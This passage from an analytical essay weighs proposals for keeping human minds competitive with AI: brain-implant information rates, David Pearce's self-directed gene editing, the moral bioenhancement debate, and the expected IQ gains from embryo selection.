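Zheng and Meister measure human output by how many different actions a person could have taken and how quickly the person chose among them. An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, with five characters to a word, types ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, rather than the five or six it would carry if all of a keyboard's dozens of keys were equally likely. The typist therefore conveys about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the fingers strike don't count, because they don't change the text.

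The same calculation gives comparable figures for implants. At five characters per word and one bit per character, dividing words per minute by twelve gives the rate in bits per second.

| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended pace for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| BrainGate speech implant, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 |
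| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | Up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Able-bodied smartphone user | 27 | 2.3 |
| BrainGate keyboard implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |

Cursor scores are not directly comparable with these. In a cursor test every target is usually equally likely, so picking the right one out of 32 conveys 5 bits. If someone used a cursor to type on a screen with 32 keys, a score of 10 bits per second would mean two letters a second, or 24 words a minute. Neuralink's participants can therefore score 10 bits per second or more on a cursor test and still write much more slowly than the typist.

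### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Musk's argument holds only if people form thoughts much faster than they can express them. Zheng and Meister test this with activities that separate taking in information from acting on it. One is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking as turning. If slow hands were the problem, they should spend much less time looking.

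Memorising cards gives a similar figure. The order of a shuffled pack contains about 226 bits, and the 2018 record holder memorised it in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The competitor did not have to recall the order until five minutes had passed, so hand or voice speed could hardly have affected the result.

Zheng and Meister's table lists higher figures for other tasks, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and, by a different method of counting, 39 for speech. Ten is therefore a rough typical value, and Angle prefers a range of 10 to 50. Even the top of that range gives little support to Musk's hopes. An implant that took an expert typist from 10 bits per second to 50 would be very useful, but a fivefold improvement is far smaller than the difference between a person and a computer. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because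 they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

One reply is that they left out most of what the brain does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* calculates that describing the body's posture as it moves takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂10 × 10), if fourteen groups of joints can each take ten positions and the body chooses among them ten times a second.

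The figure of 465 is much too high as an estimate of what the brain decides, because it treats every posture as equally likely. An elbow is usually near where it was a tenth of a second ago, and the joints move together. Counting all the positions repeats the mistake of counting all the keys on the keyboard. Sauerbrei's point still holds, since walking surely involves more than 10 bits per second of control. But Musk was complaining about how slowly he can communicate his thoughts, and faster access to the signals that keep him upright wouldn't help with that.

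Angle makes a better case for implants with many electrodes. He accepts the low rate and compares reading a brain to photographing a car's number plate. The plate has only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read it. Similarly, an implant may have to record a lot of neural activity to recover a few bits of intention reliably. He also argues that people want to see and move, not only to complete tasks. A robot could follow spoken instructions to play golf, but the person giving them wouldn't enjoy it much. These are good reasons to build high-capacity implants for patients, but they don't show that the implants would help a healthy person keep up with AI.

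Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes where the extra capacity would stop helping. An implant records neural signals, software identifies some of the brain states behind them, and the user then has to recognise and confirm what they want to say. The amount of information shrinks at each step. A better recording reduces errors, and predictive software can save the user some choices. But a better recording also captures words the user considered and rejected, or actions they prepared and then cancelled. A faster decoder therefore gives the user more to check without speeding up the checking.

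Jiang leaves open one possibility that would support Musk. The brain might produce plans or meanings faster than the body can express them, and existing measurements can't rule this out because they all depend on people acting through a natural body. If someone with an implant sustained 100 bits per second on a task with checkable answers, that would be strong evidence for it. The implants that produce text are all well below the typist's 10 bits per second, so their results don't yet help settle the question.

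A person also doesn't need to send many bits to direct a capable machine. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language and a situation. The same applies to a request to a language model. If a few typed words can start hours of work by an AI, the person's typing speed usually isn't the constraint. This supports Altman's view that people had begun to merge with machines through ordinary devices, but it also weakens the case for going beyond those devices.

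Jiang is similarly doubtful about putting skills directly into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on a particular pair of hands, hearing, and years of correcting mistakes. Copying activity from one pianist's cortex into another's would not give the second pianist the first one's muscles or reflexes. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

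### Bostrom's objections to implants

Bostrom had objected to this route in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought healthy people would have little reason to risk infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes when a computer outside the skull could give them most of the same benefits. On safety, Neuralink reported no serious adverse events from the device among its first 21 participants. But in a group that small, even a true risk of about 13% would produce no such events one time in twenty. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain also pulled back after the operation, although the company says that later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. A paralysed person might reasonably accept such uncertainty, but a healthy person who can use a keyboard has less to gain. Bostrom's objection about surgical risk becomes much weaker if Merge Labs can do without implants in brain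 tissue.

Surgery aside, he also argues that sending in more data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could use it. The eye already sends the brain millions of bits a second, and the brain has a large visual system for making sense of them. Zheng and Meister's results support him here, since they estimate that the eye takes in about a hundred million times as much information as a person's behaviour uses.

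Bostrom also argued that each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, so a computer can't simply download them, though he allowed that a brain might gradually learn to use a permanent implant. Software has since taken over some of this learning. Neuralink says that it transferred a decoding model from one participant to another while changing only 1% of its parameters, and that the model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. This suggests that signals for moving a cursor are fairly similar from person to person, but it is weak evidence about concepts, which may vary much more.

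Kurzweil has a direct answer to the complaint about thinking speed, because his devices would do some of the thinking themselves. Bostrom anticipated this answer and argued that to speed up thought in general, an implant would have to take over the work of almost the whole brain. A device that could do that would already be an artificial general intelligence, and it would work just as well on a desk, without any surgery. There would therefore be no reason to attach it to a person unless someone wanted that person to be part of the greater intelligence.

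Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a simple model to ask how long the person could remain part of such a merger. The machine's capacity can grow without limit, but Kitamura assumes that the brain must do the processing that makes a decision authentically the person's own. The brain can also exchange only so much information with the machine. There is therefore a fixed ceiling on how much the person can genuinely consent to, and AI, which improves exponentially, eventually passes it. Kitamura proposes raising the ceiling by adding brain organoids, pieces of living brain tissue grown from stem cells, but admits that a large one might change who the person is. Kitamura doesn't test the model's assumptions, but if they hold, even a perfect connection to a machine wouldn't by itself let a person make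 decisions any faster.

Kurzweil's claim that the merged being is still human faces a serious problem if, say, 99% of someone's thinking is artificial. If the artificial part needs the brain's approval to act, the person decides no faster than anyone else. Otherwise, it makes most of the decisions without the brain. Kurzweil could reply that people already act on unconscious processing they never approve and still regard the actions as their own. That comparison is more convincing for software that has developed with one person over decades than for a model that a company trained and can replace overnight.

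## Pearce's biointelligence explosion and the claim that human nature must change

Kurzweil expects machines to do nearly all of a merged person's thinking, but the British philosopher David Pearce wants living brains to stay at the centre, with computers helping people redesign them. In his 2012 chapter *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he calls human beings "organic robots" who could learn to edit their own source code. Pearce imagines people who edit their own genes, become better at editing, and then edit themselves again, much as Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine.

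He wants this for two main reasons. He thinks human beings as they are now pose the greatest danger to conscious life. He also thinks digital computers cannot be conscious, and therefore cannot be superintelligent in the fullest sense.

### How people would rewrite themselves

Germline editing changes genes that pass to descendants, while somatic editing changes cells in one living person. Pearce expects parents to select and later design their children's genes, but since he thinks that route would take hundreds or thousands of years, his explosion rests on somatic editing, which an adult could repeat many times in one life. It would go roughly like this:

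1. People change single genes, then clusters of genes, and eventually hundreds of genes and the ways in which cells read them.
2. Narrow AI, meaning software that is good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence, simulates each change before anyone tries it. The user adjusts the design and runs the simulation again.
3. The changes improve the user's thinking, which helps with designing the next changes and better software.
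4. The software becomes so easy to use that most people can take part without understanding the three billion letters of their DNA.

Pearce's example shows how quickly editing genes gets complicated. In 1999 Joe Tsien's team gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, which is part of a brain receptor, and the mice learned better. They also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then alters a second gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. The second change may well have side effects too. Someone who edits 100 genes has 4,950 pairs of changes that might interfere with each other, and 161,700 groups of three.

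Clinical trials are the usual way to find such problems, but Pearce doubts that anyone could run them properly. They would take decades, people differ genetically unless they are identical twins, and ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. So he expects people to experiment on themselves, as some already do with unlicensed drugs, and accepts that there will probably be personal tragedies.

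Pearce needs the self-experimenters because careful testing would remove most of the speed. If each round of somatic editing raised intelligence by 10%, as in Chalmers's example, and was tested for only ten years before the next began, a hundredfold increase would take forty-nine rounds, or 490 years. That is no faster than Pearce's lower estimate for the germline.

### What the computers would have to do

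People could safely skip the long trials if a computer predicted the results. In a reply printed with Pearce's chapter, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh points out that the computer would have to simulate a whole person, with the proposed changes, living in a changing world. He calls this the "Everything Engine" and says that steady increases in computing speed won't produce it. Pearce's explosion would then need a breakthrough in computing as large as the one that believers in an AI singularity expect.

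Nourbakhsh also doubts that people could debug themselves. Toyota's engineers, whose job was to prevent brake failures, missed a rare combination of conditions in which the Prius's brakes failed. In the 1980s roboticists tried to build intelligent robots by perfecting simple behaviours and adding more complex ones on top. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. Someone on a tenth set of genetic changes might likewise spend all their effort undoing the previous nine. Nourbakhsh adds that customers would depend on whoever sold the editing tools. He imagines a company that gives a discount to people who accept advertising in the form of genes that make them drink and praise a particular brand of root beer at parties.

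Relying on simulations is also hard to reconcile with Pearce's view of the mind. He suspects that no ordinary digital computer could reproduce everything a conscious mind does. These edits are meant to change how people think, so a simulation that left out something essential to thought would be a poor guide to them. Simulating the brain's chemistry may be enough to catch most dangers, as Pearce could reply, but that defense is less convincing for a plan to design a better mind. He also suggests using quantum computers for the simulations, though he expects those only later this century.

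The biology is at an early stage as well. *The biological intelligence explosion*, a forum essay that makes a similar proposal, lists some of the obstacles to editing genes in adults: edits can hit the wrong part of the genome or fail to reach every cell, and the immune system attacks the viruses that carry them. The essay also suggests that people could feed a brain that used ten times as much energy. Since the brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, the body would need roughly 2.8 times as much in total, which is less than many people use during exercise. One commenter replied that the difficulty is circulation, because the brain would need about ten times its present blood flow, twice what the whole body normally gets, and would have to lose all the extra heat.

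Another commenter doubted that people would ever get that far, because at some point a moderately enhanced researcher would decide that building an AI was easier than enhancing people's biology any further. This is a serious problem for Pearce, because his loop needs AI good enough to help redesign a brain, and AI that good would probably also be very useful for improving AI.

### Fusion, replacement and co-evolution

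Pearce answers part of this in a later paper. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, contrasts three futures:

| Future | What happens to human minds | What drives the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, as in Kurzweil | Implants join them to AI, and people eventually upload themselves | People and machines together, until the difference disappears |
| Replacement, as in Good and Yudkowsky | They become irrelevant or die out | Software that rewrites itself |
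| Co-evolution, Pearce's own forecast | Genetic editing transforms them, but they keep a living core | People, with unconscious AI as a tool |

Co-evolution is closer to fusion than the table suggests, because Pearce also expects people to have chips in their brains. In 2012 he already warned that the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence might be a "false dichotomy", since altered bodies would contain more and more synthetic parts. He still differs from Kurzweil in believing that conscious processing has to happen in living tissue.

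Pearce admits that self-enhancement looks far too slow compared with progress in computing. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century, and that rise may have stopped in well-nourished Western countries. He replies that humans and chimpanzees are genetically close, so small genetic changes can make an enormous difference to intelligence. He is right that they can, but those changes took millions of years to evolve, and we can't infer from their existence which genetic edits to make next.

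He also says that better AI will mean better editing tools. This is probably true, but it only shows that human progress could speed up along with AI. To show that people would keep up, he needs some limit on what AI can do without them, and he proposes consciousness as that limit.

### Whether superintelligence needs consciousness

Pearce's goal is "full-spectrum superintelligence". It includes the mathematical and logical ability that IQ tests measure, but also a unified perception of the world, a self, an understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters, and the ability to explore unfamiliar states of consciousness. His argument that digital computers can't achieve it has four steps:

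1. Experiences such as pain and joy are part of the world, and they are what makes anything matter.
2. A mind that could never understand such a basic part of the world would not be fully superintelligent.
3. Only something conscious can understand what experiences are like.
4. Digital computers cannot have unified conscious minds.

The fourth step is the most controversial. It starts from the binding problem, the question of how a person sees one object when different parts of the brain process its colour, edges and movement. Pearce thinks that about 80 billion separate neurons could no more add up to one experience than the population of China could become a single mind by holding hands. He conjectures that the brain solves the problem through quantum coherence, a condition in which the parts of a physical system share a single quantum state. Ordinary computers don't use quantum coherence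 to calculate, so he concludes that they will never "wake up". He acknowledges that "this is not a mainstream view".

The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warmth would destroy such states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times longer, so it is hard to see how the states could help with thinking. Pearce accepts that they are brief and suggests that experience consists of a very rapid succession of them, like the frames of a film. As a test, he predicts that sufficiently sensitive instruments would find coherent states in the brain that match the objects a person perceives, whereas most researchers would expect only noise. Nobody can do the experiment yet, and he describes his proposal for now as "little more than philosophical hand-waving".

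Even if he is right about brains, his conclusion applies only to ordinary computers. He allows that an advanced quantum computer might be conscious, though he thinks one is centuries or more away. So his argument depends on a difference between two kinds of physics, and the kind that allows consciousness may not be limited to living things.

Pearce argues more convincingly that consciousness must have effects, because people talk and write about their experiences. But this shows at most that human brains use consciousness. A machine without it might achieve the same results in some other way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A machine that has never felt pain may lack an important kind of knowledge and still predict very well what people in pain will do.

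Some of his claims from 2012 have also aged badly. He wrote that a digital computer has no self to understand and no mind to improve, "exponentially or otherwise", and he treated skill with language as dependent on consciously modelling other people. Language models have since learned to converse from text, and they do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. This happened without anyone establishing whether the models are conscious. Pearce did say that his argument was not decisive and that it would be safest to remain agnostic about what unconscious robots might achieve.

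The premise is much stronger as a claim about value. If machines without any experiences replaced us, they might do brilliant science in a world where nothing mattered to anyone. That is a good reason to prevent replacement, but not evidence that it won't happen.

Pearce's argument also gives only limited support to the claim that superhuman intelligence requires altering human beings first. The claim follows if superintelligence must be full-spectrum and Pearce is right about computers. But superintelligence is usually defined by performance alone, and people with unaltered brains could still build it in that sense.

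### Human nature as the greatest danger

Pearce's other premise is that the biggest underlying threat to the future of conscious life comes from "conserving human nature in its present guise". He ranks this above the danger of an AI that escapes control. He argues that evolution shaped men as hunters and warriors, and that they killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. When he wrote, governments were spending well over a trillion dollars a year on weapons.

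These figures show that people are dangerous, but the ranking also requires AI to be less dangerous. Pearce's confidence that it is comes largely from his view that computers can't have minds of their own. Yet an AI that pursued a goal without feeling anything could still kill people, and he concedes that we underestimate the risk from unconscious machines "at our peril".

It also isn't clear how much of the danger comes from our genes. Murder rates differ more than tenfold between countries, and they have fallen greatly in Europe since the Middle Ages, far too fast for genetic change to be the main cause. Pearce acknowledges that violence has declined as liberal and humanitarian ideas have spread. His strongest reply is that average rates of violence don't matter much once a few people can kill billions.

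Pearce considers several biological remedies. MDMA makes people feel affectionate, but only briefly, and it may damage neurons. Raising levels of the hormone oxytocin could increase trust, but might also make people easier to exploit and more hostile to outsiders. His preferred long-term solution is a stronger form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see someone hurt feel the pain too. He argues that such a person could not be deliberately cruel.

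Pearce also claims that a full-spectrum superintelligence would have to be benevolent, because it would grasp everyone's experience as vividly as its own. A counterexample is a sociopath who knows that a victim is suffering and doesn't care. Pearce replies that such a person hasn't fully represented the suffering. But if indifference always counts as proof of incomplete understanding, he has made benevolence part of the definition of full understanding, and we still don't know whether editing the brain for greater intelligence would make anyone benevolent.

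Pearce thinks the biggest problem with all these remedies is how long they would take. Wars might come first, many religious and traditional people would refuse enhancement, and he expects messy political compromises for "centuries to come". If the danger is urgent, a cure that takes centuries can't be the main protection against it. This weakens the argument as practical advice, even if changing human nature would eventually make people safer.

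### Enhanced people and the alignment problem

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want. *The biological intelligence explosion* argues that enhanced humans would pose the same problem. They would at least understand human values, which gives them some advantage over an alien machine. But societies have elaborate political systems because people don't trust their neighbours to share their goals, and it would be odd to start trusting them once they became much more intelligent.

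The essay argues that people are in one way the harder case, because an engineer can try to build an AI with good aims from the start, while nobody has ever had access to a human being's source code. This overstates the advantage with current AI. Developers can copy every number in a language model, but they can't simply read its goals from those numbers. They train it and then look at how it behaves, which is not so different from bringing up a child. But they can also test thousands of copies, switch a model off, or return to an earlier version, none of which they could legally do to a person.

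The main advantage of enhanced humans is their slowness. They can't copy themselves, and other people would usually have time to notice what they were doing. But they lose this advantage to the extent that the explosion Pearce hopes for happens.

Aligning enhanced people with Pearce's own values might not help existing people much either. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form. An enhanced person could therefore be benevolent by his standards and still want to end humanity as we know it.

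### Moral enhancement and its place in the order

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also think that unaltered human nature is too dangerous, but their argument doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they defend moral bioenhancement, the use of genetic or other biological means to make people more altruistic and just. They argue that human morality developed in small groups with simple tools. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* gives examples of its mismatch with modern life, such as our bias toward the near future and our much greater concern for people close to us than for distant strangers.

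They add that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people by driving into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many. This is because a life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. The extreme case is "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, whereas nobody could guarantee worthwhile life forever. They expect that as technology spreads the means of destruction, some of the people who get hold of them will be willing to use them.

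The philosopher John Harris calls the claim about harm absurd. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer has to wait for a threat, while a killer can act on almost any day. They seem to be right, but it doesn't follow that changing people's motives is the best protection.

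Suppose one person in a million would destroy the world if they could, which makes 8,000 among eight billion people. A perfectly effective treatment that reached a random 99% of humanity would leave 80 of them untreated. Voluntary treatment would probably leave many more, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to volunteer. This is presumably why Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008, in a passage that Harris quotes, that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Controls on plutonium or dangerous viruses work whatever people's motives are, although they can fail too.

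Harris objects that there is no virtue in doing what you must, so people have to remain free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with having one's choices determined, moral enhancement doesn't reduce it, since enhanced people would act for the same reasons as good people do now. If freedom requires undetermined choices, no treatment could fully control them. This is a good defence of freedom, but the second half creates a problem for their argument from catastrophe, because someone who remains free in that sense could still choose to use the weapon.

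People also disagree about what would count as moral improvement, which *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* lists among the main criticisms of moral bioenhancement. Pearce, for example, thinks that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, because some people who care intensely about suffering might decide to end it by ending life. Making everyone more compassionate might then increase the danger, unless it also changed what they believed compassion required.

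People often describe Persson and Savulescu as wanting moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement, and Harris accuses them of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. There are some grounds for this in their 2008 paper, where they write that faster scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse" until effective moral enhancement exists. But in 2011 they deny wanting a delay, because moral enhancement is urgent and researchers may need better minds to discover it in time.

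Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, made much the same point against Persson and Savulescu, arguing that the science that cognitive enhancement speeds up could make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that pursuing moral enhancement first threatens moral enhancement itself. Both sides can therefore agree that the research needs intelligent people, but still disagree about how widely to offer cognitive enhancement in the meantime. On Persson and Savulescu's assumptions, giving a few hundred medical researchers better memories is much less risky than doing the same for everyone.

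It may not make sense to put cognitive and moral enhancement in a strict order. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) that aiming to improve someone's thinking partly involves aiming at certain moral goods. Harris argues more simply that racism usually includes false beliefs, which better reasoning and education can correct. But the overlap is only partial, because a clever and well-informed person can still be cruel, and Persson and Savulescu are mainly worried about such people.

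Their argument supports a version of the claim that unaltered people won't survive. The danger comes from people with powerful technology, so it would exist even if nobody built a superintelligent machine. The argument doesn't show that superhuman intelligence depends on altering people first. Harris also quotes them as saying in 2008 that biomedical treatment of our moral dispositions was possible in practice "only to a very small extent".

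### Whether human nature is worth preserving

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends human nature as the basis of equal rights. By human nature he means the behaviour and characteristics typical of our species that come from our genes. He thinks people owe their equal dignity to an essential quality he calls Factor X, the whole that reason, language and emotion form together. He fears that if some people were engineered to be superior, they might claim superior rights.

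Fukuyama also objects to removing our bad traits one at a time, because he thinks the good ones depend on them. He argues that people with no aggression could not defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealous would never feel love. This directly challenges Pearce, and the mice that learned better but apparently felt more pain suggest that such connections can be real. But they have to be established case by case, because links between some traits don't show that every cruel impulse supports something valuable.

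His argument about rights is weaker. Some people are already far more intelligent than others, and we don't think this gives them more rights. An enhanced elite might well seize power, as Bernal's mechanised humans do, but that is an argument about power, and it would apply equally to a small group of unaltered people who controlled the best AI.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature*, is more concerned with who does the altering. If parents choose a child's genes to produce certain talents, he argues, the child may not be able to see their life as fully their own. A growing child can argue with their upbringing and eventually reject it, but can't do the same with their genes. Habermas accepts genetic treatment for serious disease, where we can reasonably assume that the future person would agree.

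Habermas's concern about authorship is a strong objection to some of the designer babies that Pearce expects, and to any moral enhancement that a state imposes from birth. It barely applies to the core of Pearce's proposal, in which adults edit themselves. If somatic editing ever worked as well as he hopes, grown children might be able to undo some of their parents' choices. The objection therefore gives Pearce another reason, besides speed, to prefer somatic to germline editing.

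Fukuyama and Habermas give reasons why a change in human nature could be a loss, and those reasons would still matter if the change were necessary. But neither shows that unaltered people would survive alongside superintelligent machines or could safely handle future weapons. Their arguments are most relevant to the possibility that new technology will alter people whether or not anyone planned it, because both writers identify what to protect if that starts to happen.

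The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that the idea of human nature can settle these questions. In *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009) he points out that human nature includes bad traits as well as good ones, so calling a trait natural doesn't tell us whether to keep it. We could value everything good about people without valuing human nature as a whole. He also rejects the assumption that the parts of our nature are so tightly connected that changing one would ruin the rest. Organisms have parts that can vary fairly independently, and evolution has left us with plenty of bad design.

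Buchanan's argument applies to both Fukuyama and Pearce. Fukuyama can't show that a change is wrong just by showing that it would alter human nature, and Pearce can't show that human nature as a whole must change just by pointing to the wars it has caused. Each has to say which disposition he means, what else depends on it, and whether laws or education could deal with it at less risk. Buchanan's doubts don't rule out the claim that human nature must change, but they make the general version much less useful than a specific one, such as that people need to become less willing to kill strangers.

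Pearce compares the end of present-day humanity to children growing up. The comparison works best for adults who edit themselves gradually, since they might remain the same people throughout, and badly for people who refuse to change and then die out. It also assumes that our successors will be a more mature version of us. Eden and colleagues report the philosopher David Roden's worry that humanity's moral heritage could vanish after superintelligence arrives, whether the new minds are artificial or biological in origin. If he is right, basing superintelligence on living brains would not be enough to preserve what people now value.

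## Embryo selection: how much biology can add, and how fast

Pearce wants adults to edit their own genes, but for now the biological enhancers that healthy adults use are drugs, whose measured effects are modest and uneven. The review *Pills or Push-Ups* cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant mainly used to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had a large effect on healthy people, 1.4 standard deviations. But *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the benefit as "some effect on memory", with no significant improvement in attention or in executive function (skills such as planning and self-control). *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports an experiment in which the drug improved people's sense of wellbeing but not their test scores, though many of them were already near the maximum score for attention.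 Modafinil did help in the trials that Bostrom and Sandberg reviewed, but a small later trial, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), found that it made no significant difference on any test. *Pills or Push-Ups* concludes that such drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

### From eggs to a ranked list

Choosing among embryos could make a larger and more lasting difference than a pill, though only to people who don't exist yet. Clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis since the 1990s. According to *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)*, companies began selling tests for traits that depend on many genes only in 2019. The procedure goes like this:

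1. Doctors collect a woman's eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory, which is in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A typical cycle produces three to eight viable embryos.
2. The laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA at a large number of positions where people commonly differ.
3. Software converts the readings into a polygenic score for each trait, which is a prediction made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants.
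4. The parents compare the scores and choose an embryo, which the clinic transfers to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, they try the next one on the list.

To build a score, researchers run a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimates how strongly each variant is associated with a higher or lower value of the trait. That estimate becomes the variant's weight. To score an embryo, they multiply the number of copies it carries of each variant (zero, one or two) by the variant's weight, then add up the results.

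The weights come from correlations. A variant may predict intelligence because it affects the brain, because it is usually inherited with another variant that does, or because it is common in families that have other advantages. The reason doesn't matter for predicting how strangers will do on a test, but it matters a great deal for choosing between sibling embryos, and even more for editing genes.

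### The size of the gain

Parents gain from selection only to the extent that their embryos differ and the score can detect the differences. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is:

**expected gain = expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws × spread of predicted scores among siblings**

If someone draws ten random numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the largest will be 1.54 on average. The best of ten embryos should therefore score 1.54 standard deviations above the family average.

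The spread depends on how well the score predicts IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population. Siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so their scores have about half the variance of scores among unrelated people. If a score explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ, the spread among siblings is therefore 15 × √(*r*²/2).

Common variants appear to account for roughly half of the variation in adult intelligence. An ideal score that captured all of this would have a spread of 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points, among one couple's embryos. Selecting the best of ten would then add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. A score that explains 10% of the variance is closer to what exists. Its spread is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points, so the same selection would add about 5 points. The ideal score explains five times as much variance but gives only a little over twice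 the gain, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained.

The ideal figures, in the middle column below, are estimates in IQ points from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), which started most of the later discussion. The last column applies the formula to the weaker score.

| Selection | Ideal score | Score that explains 10% of variance |
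|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.9 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Under 65 | Not estimated |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Under 130 | Not estimated |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand barely doubles the gain, because each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far. No one can collect a thousand eggs from one woman, either. Shulman and Bostrom expected a single round of selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

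*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, compares 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Its author expected the relevant genes to be identified within five to ten years. Ten years later, researchers have found many of the variants, but the scores based on them are still far from the ideal case.

### Several generations in a laboratory

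The last two rows of the table depend on iterated embryo selection, which doesn't yet exist for humans. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing it in its current form in 2009. A laboratory would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, and turn those cells into sperm and eggs within about six months. It would then cross the new sperm and eggs to make more embryos, and repeat the cycle before implanting any of them.

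Ten generations would take about five years in the laboratory, compared with about 250 years if people had children at twenty-five. Sparrow's *In vitro eugenics* (2013) described the laboratory process as the deliberate breeding of human beings, so the process revives the dispute over eugenics that surrounds Haldane's scheme.

Shulman and Bostrom give upper limits for repeated selection because the returns diminish. Selection depends on genetic variation among the embryos and uses it up as favourable variants become universal. Starting with a small group of founders would also lead to inbreeding, which causes disease when a child inherits two copies of a harmful recessive variant. A laboratory could start with many donors, but then the child would share less DNA with the intended parents. Gwern Branwen's cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, notes that crossing the final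 embryos with the parents' own cells would restore some of the genetic relatedness but undo much of the gain.

The limit of 130 points is also hard to interpret. IQ tests rank people against one another, and a normal curve predicts that nobody with an IQ of 230 has ever lived. The figure shows how far the sum of small genetic effects could in principle move, assuming they keep adding up far outside the range where they have been measured. Breeding has shown that they sometimes do. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a company working on embryo editing, reports that breeding has made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants. But weight is much easier to measure than intelligence, and breeders could look at the grown chickens in each generation before choosing the next parents.

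Repeated selection in a laboratory removes that check. If a score were based on a slightly wrong account of what makes a brain work well, each of ten rounds of selection would add to the error, and nobody would find out until the first child grew up.

The practical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice, but doing it with human cells has proved much harder. Branwen thought the complete process was more than ten years away and guessed that the first optimised embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. He also pointed out that laboratory success doesn't guarantee that anyone will use a technique, since many people wrongly expected human cloning to follow soon after animal cloning.

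### Karavani's lower estimate

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested the formula with a real polygenic score. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests and simulated ten children for each pair. The score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and the best of five about 2.5. The formula gives 3.4 and 2.6, so it holds up quite well.

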